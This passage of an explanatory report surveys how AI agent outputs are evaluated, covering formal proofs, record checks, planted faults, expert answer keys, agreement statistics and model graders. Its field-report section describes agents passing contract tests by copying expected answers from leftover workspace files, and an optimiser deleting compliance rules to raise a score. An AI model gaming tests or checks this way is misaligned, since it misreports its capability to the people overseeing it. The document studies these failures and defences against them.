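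The maintainers' standard also varies, since they rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had already accepted. Much of this disagreement was over finishing touches, because they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. When METR repeated the comparison with that looser standard, the models' scores were again about half their test scores. The agents had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the gap may have changed.

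### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input that a specification describes, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Someone states a property of the program in a formal language, a person or an AI writes a proof that the program has it, and a proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust its author.

Until recently such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026)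 says the researchers converted these tests automatically into formal specifications. The proofs run to about 180 million lines.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs, once compiled, exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or violating an assertion. An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and expects always to hold. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

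OpenNET reports that while building proofs of this limited property, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. But the guarantee does not cover larger inputs, functions that no fuzz test calls, or the same library compiled for another processor. It also does not ensure that the library's results are right, so an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy the property.

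Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which are behaviours that conflict with the implicit rules of how the software should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a payment program that refunds the same order twice may run without any error. Someone has to write down the implicit rule before a proof can rule out such a bug.

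Some software can be checked against an exact written standard, but few questions in medicine or law have one. For example, RFC 1950 is a public standard for zlib, a format many programs use for compressed data, and Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to it.

A proof's guarantee also depends on the software that runs the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing another implementation of zlib, this one verified in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a Lean program needs to run. The verified code itself produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to the passage quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026). Both of the reported bugs were outside what the proofs covered.

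Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that a checked proof shows only that a model of the code meets its specification. As proofs become easier to produce, they expect writing the model and the specification to become the hard part. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software packages into formal languages, which led to 16 fixes for bugs and related faults. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not yet a way to establish that the code is correct. Their employer does formal verification for clients, so they have an interest in the argument, but the Lean case supports it. When one AI model writes the code, the specification and the proof, the same misunderstanding of the task can also enter both the code and the specification, and the proof will still pass.

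### Comparison with authoritative records

Many agents write reports, and a tester can check parts of a report without judging the whole. For example, the tester can check whether a budget figure matches the ledger.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) used this approach on agents in four simulated public services: a city's budget round, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a region's waterway monitoring. The researchers gave ten language models a folder of records for each service and vague instructions, such as "Do what you want." If a model wrote a file, they compared its figures and counts with the records.

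Kozachek and Srivastava had also asked seven practitioners, each with a doctorate on applied AI in one of these fields, to rate how substantial the models' work was on a five-point scale. On runs that two of them rated, their agreement was only 0.36 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kozachek and Srivastava give this low agreement as one reason for checking files against the records instead of rating their quality.

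Under the vague instructions, the agent wrote nothing in most runs, so only 1.4% of all runs ended with a file that contradicted the records. When it wrote more than boilerplate, the file contradicted the records in about one run in eight. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote accurate files with checkable content in 37.2% of its runs and contradicted the records in 13.3%. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, contradicted them in 35% of runs when the researchers told it to look at the files and see what needed doing.

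The researchers' own university used the test to choose an assistant for admissions advice. It chose Mistral Small, partly because no file the model wrote contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate. But under the vague instructions, Mistral Small had produced a file or set itself a task in only 3.3% of its runs. A model that writes nothing can't contradict a record, so checks against records need a second measure of whether the agent did the work at all.

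Kozachek and Srivastava could treat the records as correct because they had written them themselves. Operators have to decide which of their records to treat as correct, and for which facts. A bank can largely rely on its ledger for a customer's balance. A pharmacy's records show which drugs a patient has collected, but they are weak evidence about whether she should keep taking them.

### Faults planted on purpose

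A tester who breaks a system on purpose should know what is wrong with it. Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) did this to two demonstration online shops in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*. Each shop consists of microservices, which are small programs that each do one job, such as taking payments or sending email, and call each other over a network. The researchers overloaded processors, dropped network traffic, shut down components and installed faulty code. They then gave agents the system's measurements, its logs and traces of how requests passed from one program to the next. An agent had to name the faulty component and the type of fault, and cite its evidence.

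Cai and colleagues found that many planted faults do not make usable test cases, so the command that caused a fault cannot always serve as the reference answer. Sometimes the shop repeated the failed requests or started extra copies of a program, and nothing visibly went wrong. In other cases an alarm went off, but the data contained too little for even an expert to work out the cause. A fault could also turn into a different one, as when pressure on a processor led the system to kill a program for running out of memory, and the label based on the original command no longer matched what had happened.

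The researchers therefore planted each fault several times and asked experts what the data showed. Detection software proposed evidence, three reliability engineers independently confirmed or revised it, and a senior engineer settled the remaining disagreements. The labels describe what an expert should observe, not what the command that planted the fault did. In one case, the reference answer traces errors from the payment service through the checkout service to order placement, and specifies at least 882 errors at each step. The researchers kept 503 cases from a much larger pool of planted faults.

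This selection makes the test fairer, but it also removes faults that experts could not trace, which operators still have to deal with. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their planted faults usually have a single cause, while real failures often have several at once. An agent can also lose points if it finds the right cause through evidence that the experts did not list.

A clinic could test a renewal agent similarly by adding a very poor kidney result to an invented patient's file. If the agent renewed her metformin, the tester would know what it had overlooked. A doctor would still have to decide how poor and how recent the result must be for the agent to refuse. If the tester left the result out, as in the original metformin case, the doctor would have to decide whether the agent should have asked for a blood test.

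### Who writes the specification

With all five methods, evaluators must ask who wrote the specification and whether it was right, instead of whether a particular output is right. In these examples, the specifications came from benchmark builders, developers who had to write tests for their own fixes, fuzz-test writers, record keepers and a few reliability engineers. Few of them were deciding what counts as good work by an AI agent in general.

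This can still be worthwhile, because an expert makes a decision once and a program can apply it to a million cases. But if the decision is wrong, the program repeats the error in every case the decision covers. Dong and colleagues recommend testing each checker on valid alternative solutions as well as wrong ones, and attempting a sample of tasks before release to confirm that they can be solved. They also want domain experts to define which results a profession would accept.

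## Domain experts as the source of reference answers

When no program can check whether an agent's work is right, test builders usually ask domain experts for the correct answers. These look like facts once they are in the answer key, but errors can enter at every step of the procedure that produces them.

### How a panel produces a label

The test builder first has to find people who know the subject, and expertise is often narrower than a job title suggests. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check AI-written research reports. In their pilot, specialists in one branch of language-model research were slower and made more errors when they checked a report on a neighbouring branch. Professors often knew the fine details less well than PhD students, so the researchers recruited current PhD students. A kidney specialist on a panel for the renewal agent may likewise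 judge metformin well and acne drugs badly.

The experts then need instructions. For the metformin request, they need to know whether to say what a careful doctor would do given the pharmacy record or what would be good for the patient. They also need to know which evidence they may look up and whether they may answer "cannot tell". Without that option, a doctor who would normally order a blood test has to guess, and her guess goes into the answer key as a medical opinion. Practice cases help show whether the experts understand the instructions the same way.

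Next, at least two experts label each case without seeing each other's answers. This independence is easy to lose. In the pilot by Huang and colleagues, second reviewers from a slightly different field often deferred to the first reviewer, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Finally, someone has to settle the disputed cases. A majority vote is quick, but it overrules the one doctor who noticed the kidney problem. Discussion gives her a chance to explain, though a more confident colleague may talk her out of her answer. A senior expert can decide, as the senior engineer did for the faults that Cai and colleagues planted, but then the label is one person's opinion again. Whichever method the test builder uses, the original labels and the reasons for them are worth keeping, because the final label doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

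### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases that two experts label the same way, for example when two doctors independently review the same 100 renewal requests.

| | Doctor B approves | Doctor B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A approves | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Doctor A refuses | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 requests, so raw agreement is 90%. But both doctors approve most requests, and they would often agree even if each picked her ten refusals at random. The agreement expected by chance is

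pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the doctors cover. If pₒ is the observed agreement,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

The table shows why kappa is so much lower than 90%. Of the 15 requests that at least one doctor refused, both refused only five. If each doctor had refused half of all requests, the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. An evaluator should publish the whole table, because readers need to know how common each answer is to interpret either raw agreement or kappa.

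Nolla Health's pilot in Utah requires 95% agreement between the AI and physicians. If the physicians approved 95% of requests, a program that approved every request would meet that requirement, though its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be zero.

A high kappa doesn't make the labels correct either, since both doctors may lack the same blood test.

### What physicians disagree about in HealthBench

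HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how language models respond in 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI had 262 physicians write rubrics for the conversations. Each criterion in a rubric adds or subtracts up to ten points, and OpenAI uses a model grader to determine which criteria a response meets. To check that grader, OpenAI also had physicians judge responses against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations.

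*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these 60,896 judgments, in each of which a physician said whether a response met a criterion. The 186 physicians judged 29,511 cases, 94.1% of which had exactly two physicians. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa is roughly 0.36.

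To find where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted a model that treats each label as the sum of an overall average, an effect for the physician, an effect for the criterion, and a remainder. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the labels and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the individual case.

The low figure for physicians means that a few unusually strict or lenient doctors are not the main source of disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Choosing physicians by specialty may not help much either. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a statistically significant difference in how often physicians disagreed.

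Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgment, but some of it must come from real differences between responses, because some responses meet a criterion and others don't. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within cases is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, or about 0.11 here, and the total variance is 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement between physicians about the same case still accounts for about three-fifths of the variation in the labels.

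Some of the disagreement may also arise because the same physician can judge the same case differently at different times. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer, their second diagnosis matched their first only 53% of the time.

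#### Missing information and medical uncertainty

In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty was "reducible" if the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, and "irreducible" if medicine has no clear answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
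| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Disagreement was about twice as high when information was missing or unclear, while true medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. The second result covers only whether a response met a criterion, which is easier for physicians to judge than which treatment is right. Two doctors can disagree about the treatment and still agree that the response should have admitted the uncertainty. Among the groups of criteria in HealthBench, the one about hedging had the lowest rate of disagreement, at 19.2%.

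Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Better cases could still be worthwhile. If test builders could lower the disagreement rate in cases with reducible uncertainty to the 13.2% found in cases with none, the share of disputed cases in this sample would fall from about 19% to 13%. That assumes the missing information causes the disagreement, which a comparison of existing conversations can't prove.

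A well-designed case can still leave out a relevant fact, because real patients leave things out and a good renewal agent has to notice. A test builder could include the metformin case with and without the kidney result, provided the panel has agreed beforehand on what the agent should do in each. If the test builder offers only the case without the result and asks "renew or refuse?", some doctors will assume normal kidneys and others won't, so their disagreement will have little to do with medicine.

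### DeepFact and its hidden test of the experts

Agreement statistics can't measure how often experts are right, so an evaluator also needs cases with known answers, and the experts must not know which cases these are. Huang and colleagues at Duke University and Amazon ran such a test using reports by "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long surveys of a technical question. A report may contain hundreds of factual claims, and checking one difficult claim can take hours.

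Each expert had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the field as first author. The experts each wrote six research questions about their own specialties, three research agents answered them, and each expert picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, so it appears to draw on five experts, in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. The experts knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden checks.

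The researchers prioritized checking claims that were central to a report and claims that an automatic checker had flagged. The experts judged whether the scientific literature supported each claim. Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 had known answers.

The researchers created 120 of these by putting an error into a real sentence from a report. They based the errors on mistakes they had seen research agents make. For example, they swapped the names of two studies in one sentence, changed a resistance gene's frequency from one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300 in another, and turned "among the factors" into "the primary factor" in a third. The other 23 were true claims with a citation and a narrow scope, which a language model and then a person had checked against the source.

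Working alone, the experts were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims. About a month after the exercise, the researchers showed them those claims and the method for making them, and the experts confirmed 99.3% of the known answers. So the experts had mostly missed things they accepted once the researchers pointed them out.

#### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues then used the experts differently. In their procedure, called audit-then-score, the answer key can change:

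1. Experts label the claims, and their labels become the first version of the answer key.
2. A fact-checking agent, the "challenger", judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with the key, it has to submit its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor, here the original expert, compares the challenger's case with the existing one and changes the label if the challenger's is stronger.
4. The researchers update the key and only then score the challenger against it.

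They repeated this with three challengers, each stronger than the last. The second and third used DeepFact-Eval, a fact-checking agent the researchers had built.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Experts' accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
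| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The experts did not need to look at every dispute. In a simulation where they audited a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round, accuracy still reached 89.5%. When they audited only a quarter, it reached 76.2%.

### Whether experts audit better than they label

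Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as one-time labellers. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains that an expert who starts from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgment, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once.

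The experts also got better tools. Huang and colleagues report how often the experts and the agent were each right in the first audit, so the experts' improvement can be roughly split between the agent's help and their own judgment. Converted into claims, the reported rates show that the experts working alone were right on 87 of the 143, the agent alone on 104, and the experts after the audit on 115. Copying the agent's verdict every time would have gained 17 claims, and the experts' judgment about when to follow it gained another 11.

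Audits without people support the same conclusion. When one agent audited another's verdicts, the resulting verdicts were more accurate than the audited agent's own. It made little difference whether the stronger agent audited the weaker one or the reverse. Huang and colleagues infer that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. If that is right, much of the experts' improvement came from the evidence the agents had found.

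Repeated exposure may have contributed too. The same experts returned to the same claims, and the three audits together took about half as long as the first pass. Some experts might have caught their own mistakes on a second reading without help, but the number is unknown because the experiment had no group that reviewed the claims again without an agent.

Persuasive but wrong explanations did limited damage on the hidden claims. In the first audit, experts gave up the correct answer on four of the 23 claims where they had been right and the agent was wrong. They also kept a wrong answer on eight of the 40 claims where the agent was right. The largest group of remaining errors was the 16 claims that both had gotten wrong, none of which the experts corrected. An audit starts from a disagreement, so it can miss errors that the expert and the agent share, just as the panels of model graders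 can miss errors that their members share.

#### Planted errors and ordinary claims

The planted errors reasonably imitate some real mistakes, since the researchers copied the types from real reports. But each one has a definite answer that a reader can find in the right source. Many real claims combine several papers or concern a disputed question, and experts may do worse on those with or without an agent. Huang and colleagues also note that their fact-checkers can only compare a claim with the existing literature, which may not address it or may conflict.

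The mix of claims matters even more, because 84% of the hidden claims were false, compared with an estimated 27% of the ordinary claims in the test set. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84% on the hidden test, well above the unaided experts. So part of the rise to 90.9% could have come from experts becoming more suspicious, although suspicion alone can't explain a score above 84%.

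For the same reason, 60.8% is not an estimate of how often experts label ordinary claims correctly. If all 56 of their mistakes were false claims that they had accepted, they would have missed 47% of the planted errors but would still label about 87% of ordinary claims correctly, because most of those are true. An evaluator who uses hidden cases should report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims separately.

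Some evidence comes from errors that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues ran the DeepFact-Eval agent on 200 claims from ExpertQA, an older expert-labeled benchmark, and its verdicts differed from 90 of the labels. They gave 30 of the disputed claims to new experts, who saw neither the old label nor the agent's verdict. The new experts agreed with the agent's verdict on 28. They could use search engines and language models, so they may have shared some of the agent's errors, but its explanations could not have persuaded them. This supports the claim that one-time expert labels contain many mistakes, at least among those a good fact-checker disputes.

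The experiment shows that experts do better with an agent's evidence than alone, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of auditing. The evaluation may also be circular, because DeepFact-Eval helped revise the answer key on which it later scored 83.4%, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier system. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit a key to the challengers' habits. They plan a new expert audit whenever the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts.

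### Judging the quality of professional work

Each DeepFact claim was either supported by the literature or not. Experts often have to judge less definite questions, such as whether a legal memo is good or a research plan is worth funding.

GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's output with a human's without knowing which was which. Two graders agreed about 71% of the time. That figure pools all the occupations, so it doesn't show whether lawyers agree more often than financial analysts. A grader's preference also doesn't establish that the work is correct, since a grader may prefer a clearly written contract and overlook a missing clause. In GDPval-AA,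 a later version by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a model grader does the comparisons, which makes the test cheaper to run but adds no expert judgments.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals, a task with even less of an answer key. The study recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

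Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of the discussion. Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed on 49% of all preferences, so discussion by itself did not bring the two pairs closer together. Agreement was higher, at 68%, only among the preferences in which a researcher reported strong confidence, which were less than a fifth of the total.

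The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a single, strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers would agree with an estimated 77% of these labels. The filter makes the labels more reliable but removes the close decisions that research managers find hardest.

A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. That figure is correct, since they had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in pairs for every 15 proposals. More time might have reduced the disagreement, especially where it came from misreading.

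The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, narrowly above chance. None of the other models did clearly better than guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so small differences mean little. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model may have judged the proposals badly or by different priorities from those of the researcher who supplied the label.

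### What to record when experts disagree

An evaluator who collects only experts' labels can't tell why the experts disagreed, and each cause of disagreement needs a different entry in the answer key. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between their researchers and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 26% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 11%, the proposal's text was confusing or it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question. In 44%, the researchers had different expectations about what would work, or gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. The remaining 19% had other causes.

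When an expert has made a mistake, the answer key should contain the corrected answer. Suppose a doctor approves a prescription renewal because she overlooked a specialist's note that stopped the drug, then changes her mind when a colleague points to the note. The evaluator should record her first answer, the note, and who made the correction and when, so that someone else can reopen the question if the correction was wrong. The evaluator also has to rescore any agent tested on the old key and state which version of the key each score refers to.

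If the experts disagree because information is missing, a single label would hide the reason. In the metformin case, the evaluator should record that nobody had a recent kidney result, and can use "renew if the result is normal, refuse if it is poor, and ask for a test if there is none" as the reference answer. A majority vote for "renew" would penalise an agent that asked for the test.

Some questions have no single right answer, even when every expert has the full record. One doctor may prefer a 90-day supply because patients often forget to reorder, while another prefers 30 days so that she hears from the patient sooner. For such questions, the evaluator should record every answer the experts consider acceptable, how many chose each, and their reasons. An agent then fails only if its answer lies outside that range. If experts disagree about what will happen, such as the result of an experiment,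 the evaluator can record their predictions and check them later.

An operator may still need one rule for all its patients, and can choose the 30-day supply. The answer key should then list it as the operator's policy and name the person who chose it, so that nobody mistakes it for a medical finding. Evaluators should report scores on such cases separately from scores on cases where the experts agree, because otherwise an agent could appear to improve at medicine when it has only learned one operator's preferences.

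## Grading many outputs from a few expert judgments

Experts can't review everything an agent produces, so they write rubrics or label a sample of outputs. Evaluators then adjust a model grader's instructions until its grades match the experts' judgments closely enough, and use it to grade the rest. For example, a clinic whose doctors have labelled 200 prescription renewals could have a model grade the next 100,000.

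*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish the practice of using language models to grade chatbots. Developers now also use model graders' verdicts to train models and filter training data, according to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). A grader's consistent mistakes can therefore end up in the next model's behaviour.

A grader also needs evidence about what the agent did. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as graders on 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office software. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of successful attempts a grader approves with the share of its approvals that are correct. GPT-5-mini scored 59 out of 100 when it saw only the record of an attempt, and 72 when it could also search the web or inspect what the agent had left behind. With the same tools,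 DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 64 to 77. These scores are modest, because a grader that approved everything would score 67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Medical errors that rubrics miss

A rubric lowers the score for an error only if one of its criteria covers that error. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often rubrics catch errors by putting single errors into medical answers written by OpenAI's o3 model. The questions came from HealthBench; HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot; and LiveMedBench, which draws on real cases posted online.

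The researchers defined 13 types of error from earlier studies of medical AI. They used two models to select the types that could fit each answer, since a dosage error, for example, needs an answer that mentions a drug. If both models selected a type, a third made one small edit to introduce that error. A program checked that the edit stayed within set limits, and a language model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The benchmark's own rubric and grader were then used to score the original and edited answers.

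Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the edit could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers gave the same answer on 69.2% of pairs. They were unanimous about wrong doses, wrong thresholds and advice to wait when the patient needed care, but divided over invented evidence. In one pair, the edit attached a made-up study to a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the treatment, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent.

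Most of the inserted errors left the score exactly where it was.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Error lowered the score | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Some scores rose because model graders are inconsistent. When Farrow and colleagues graded the HealthBench pairs again with the same grader, 13% moved to a different column. If this noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, the errors lowered the score in only about 20% of HealthBench pairs and 3% of HealthBench Professional pairs. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench.

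HealthBench results varied widely by type of error. The last column below shows how often the rubric had no question-specific criterion covering the content the edit changed, as judged by a majority of three language models.

| Inserted error | Score fell | Unchanged | Score rose | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 24% |
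| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 45% |
| Drug unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 47% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 88% |

A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that the answer should send the patient to hospital, but she can't list every number an answer might get wrong. If a rubric for prescription renewals gives points for noticing a missing kidney test, an agent could notice it, double the dose of another drug, and still get full marks.

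A criterion that stated the relevant fact helped, but longer rubrics did not solve the problem. On HealthBench and LiveMedBench, scores changed more often on questions with more criteria, but the extra changes went in both directions. In a separate experiment with pairs of right and wrong medical answers, removing the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%.

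These percentages are not estimates of how many real errors the benchmarks miss, because the mix of inserted errors may differ from the mix in real answers. The original answers may also have contained errors, since nobody verified them. But the experiment does show that an answer with a dangerous dose can still get a high rubric score.

### What targeted criteria and web searches recover

Farrow and colleagues tried two ways of finding the missed errors. They first wrote a criterion for each of the 13 error types and had GPT-4.1 apply all of them to the HealthBench answers. The matching criterion caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but only 30.8% of the wrong doses, 16.7% of the wrong thresholds and 2.2% of the omissions. Most criteria raised false alarms on less than 2% of the original answers, but the criterion for failing to ask for more information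 flagged about 45% of them.

The high figure for invented evidence was misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader still marked 29 of them as fabricated. In one case, its stated reason was that 2026 was in the future. With real studies from before 2024, it was wrong on eight out of ten. The grader apparently treated most specific citations as invented. It raised few false alarms on the original answers, perhaps because they seldom cited specific studies.

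The second method used Google searches to check 380 pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched for each one and judged whether the results supported it. It identified the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged 87.5% of those errors as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed.

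However, it also flagged the original wording in 55.3% of pairs. Nobody checked whether these were real mistakes by o3 or false alarms. If they were all false alarms, and 50 of 1,000 statements in a clinic's records were wrong, the search would flag about 44 of the wrong statements and 525 of the correct ones. A doctor would have to review nearly 570 flags to find the 44 errors. Better medical sources might reduce the false alarms, but the researchers could not afford to test a more thorough method, which produced about 170 claims per answer.

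### A field report from contract and code review

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of using model graders to improve agents automatically. An optimiser (a language model) rewrites the agent's instructions, a grader scores the agent's work, and the system keeps the changes that raise the score. Nine of the ten sets of test cases came from contract and compliance review, and one came from software quality.

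The compliance labels came from human contract reviewers, who recorded whether each clause broke the rules, marked the relevant text and explained their decision. The program that loaded these records labelled a clause compliant whenever a particular string was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, and the agent correctly reported this, but the grader used the wrong label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job.

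In another case, agents passed all 47 contract tests after finding files in their workspace from earlier runs that contained the expected answers. In a clean workspace without file access, the agent passed 32 tests (68.1%). Wahi calls this the agent's true capability, but it is the pass rate without copying, since it still depends on the same labels and grader. Wahi discovered the cheating through a faulty test whose reference answer required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no agent would do after an honest reading of the contract.

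The software benchmark needed quality scores from 1 to 5 for 54 directories of code, but senior engineers had scored only 15. Wahi's team tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then used it to score the other 39. Wahi admits that this makes a language model the source of correct answers, which the paper warns against, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

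The team also tuned a grader's instructions on the 15 directories until its score exactly matched the reference on 12 of them (80%). With the same instructions, the grader matched on 28 of all 54 directories (51.9%). If it still matched on the original 12, it matched on only 16 of the other 39. Some of those mismatches may be errors in the answer key, since a model wrote the key for those 39. But 15 cases were too few either way, because even without tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

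Rewriting the grader's rubric did not help. Exact agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3% over four rounds of stricter definitions and extra rules. It reached 51.9% when the team changed the output format to put the grader's reasons before its score. Wahi treats this as the only reliable gain, but it is only three more matches than the original rubric achieved, in a single run, so it needs replication.

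#### Wahi's remedy and its limits

Wahi keeps the model grader but does not let it make the final decision. Agents work in a sandbox that contains no saved answers, and the model that proposes a change cannot apply it. Simple programs check each proposal for problems such as instructions that tell the agent to read files, and they can reject a change that a reviewing model would approve. The system then reruns the tests and undoes any change that lowers the pass rate. Wahi also adds test cases that an agent can pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

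In about 50 rounds of changes, these checks blocked or reversed 13. Six of those had the reviewing model's approval but then lowered the pass rate, in one set of cases from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The reviewing model has the same weaknesses as any other model grader, and Wahi concedes that an optimiser allowed several attempts may simply learn what the reviewer accepts. The programs catch only anticipated problems, and they don't help when a grader ranks a stray semicolon above an illegal three-year contract term, as one did. Most sets had fewer than 20 cases, every model came from one family, and outsiders can't rerun the tests because the systems are internal.

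Undoing changes that lower the pass rate would not have restored the tax rules either, because deleting those rules raised the pass rate. Somebody had to compare the label with what the reviewer had written to find that error.

### How errors in the answer key distort a score

When every verdict is yes or no, the effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate. Let a be the agent's true accuracy and r the probability that the answer key is right about a case. If the agent and the key make independent errors, they agree at the same rate as two independent graders, so the measured score is

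ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

For an agent that is right 95% of the time and a key that is right 90% of the time, this gives 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. A perfect agent scores 0.90, because it loses a point wherever the key is wrong. The errors in the key also shrink the gap between the two agents from five percentage points to four. An evaluator who knows r can recover the true accuracy:

a = (score + r − 1) / (2r − 1).

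This no longer works when the agent and the key tend to be wrong about the same cases. Let s be the share of cases on which both are wrong. They are then both right on a + r − 1 + s of the cases, and the measured score is

a + r − 1 + 2s.

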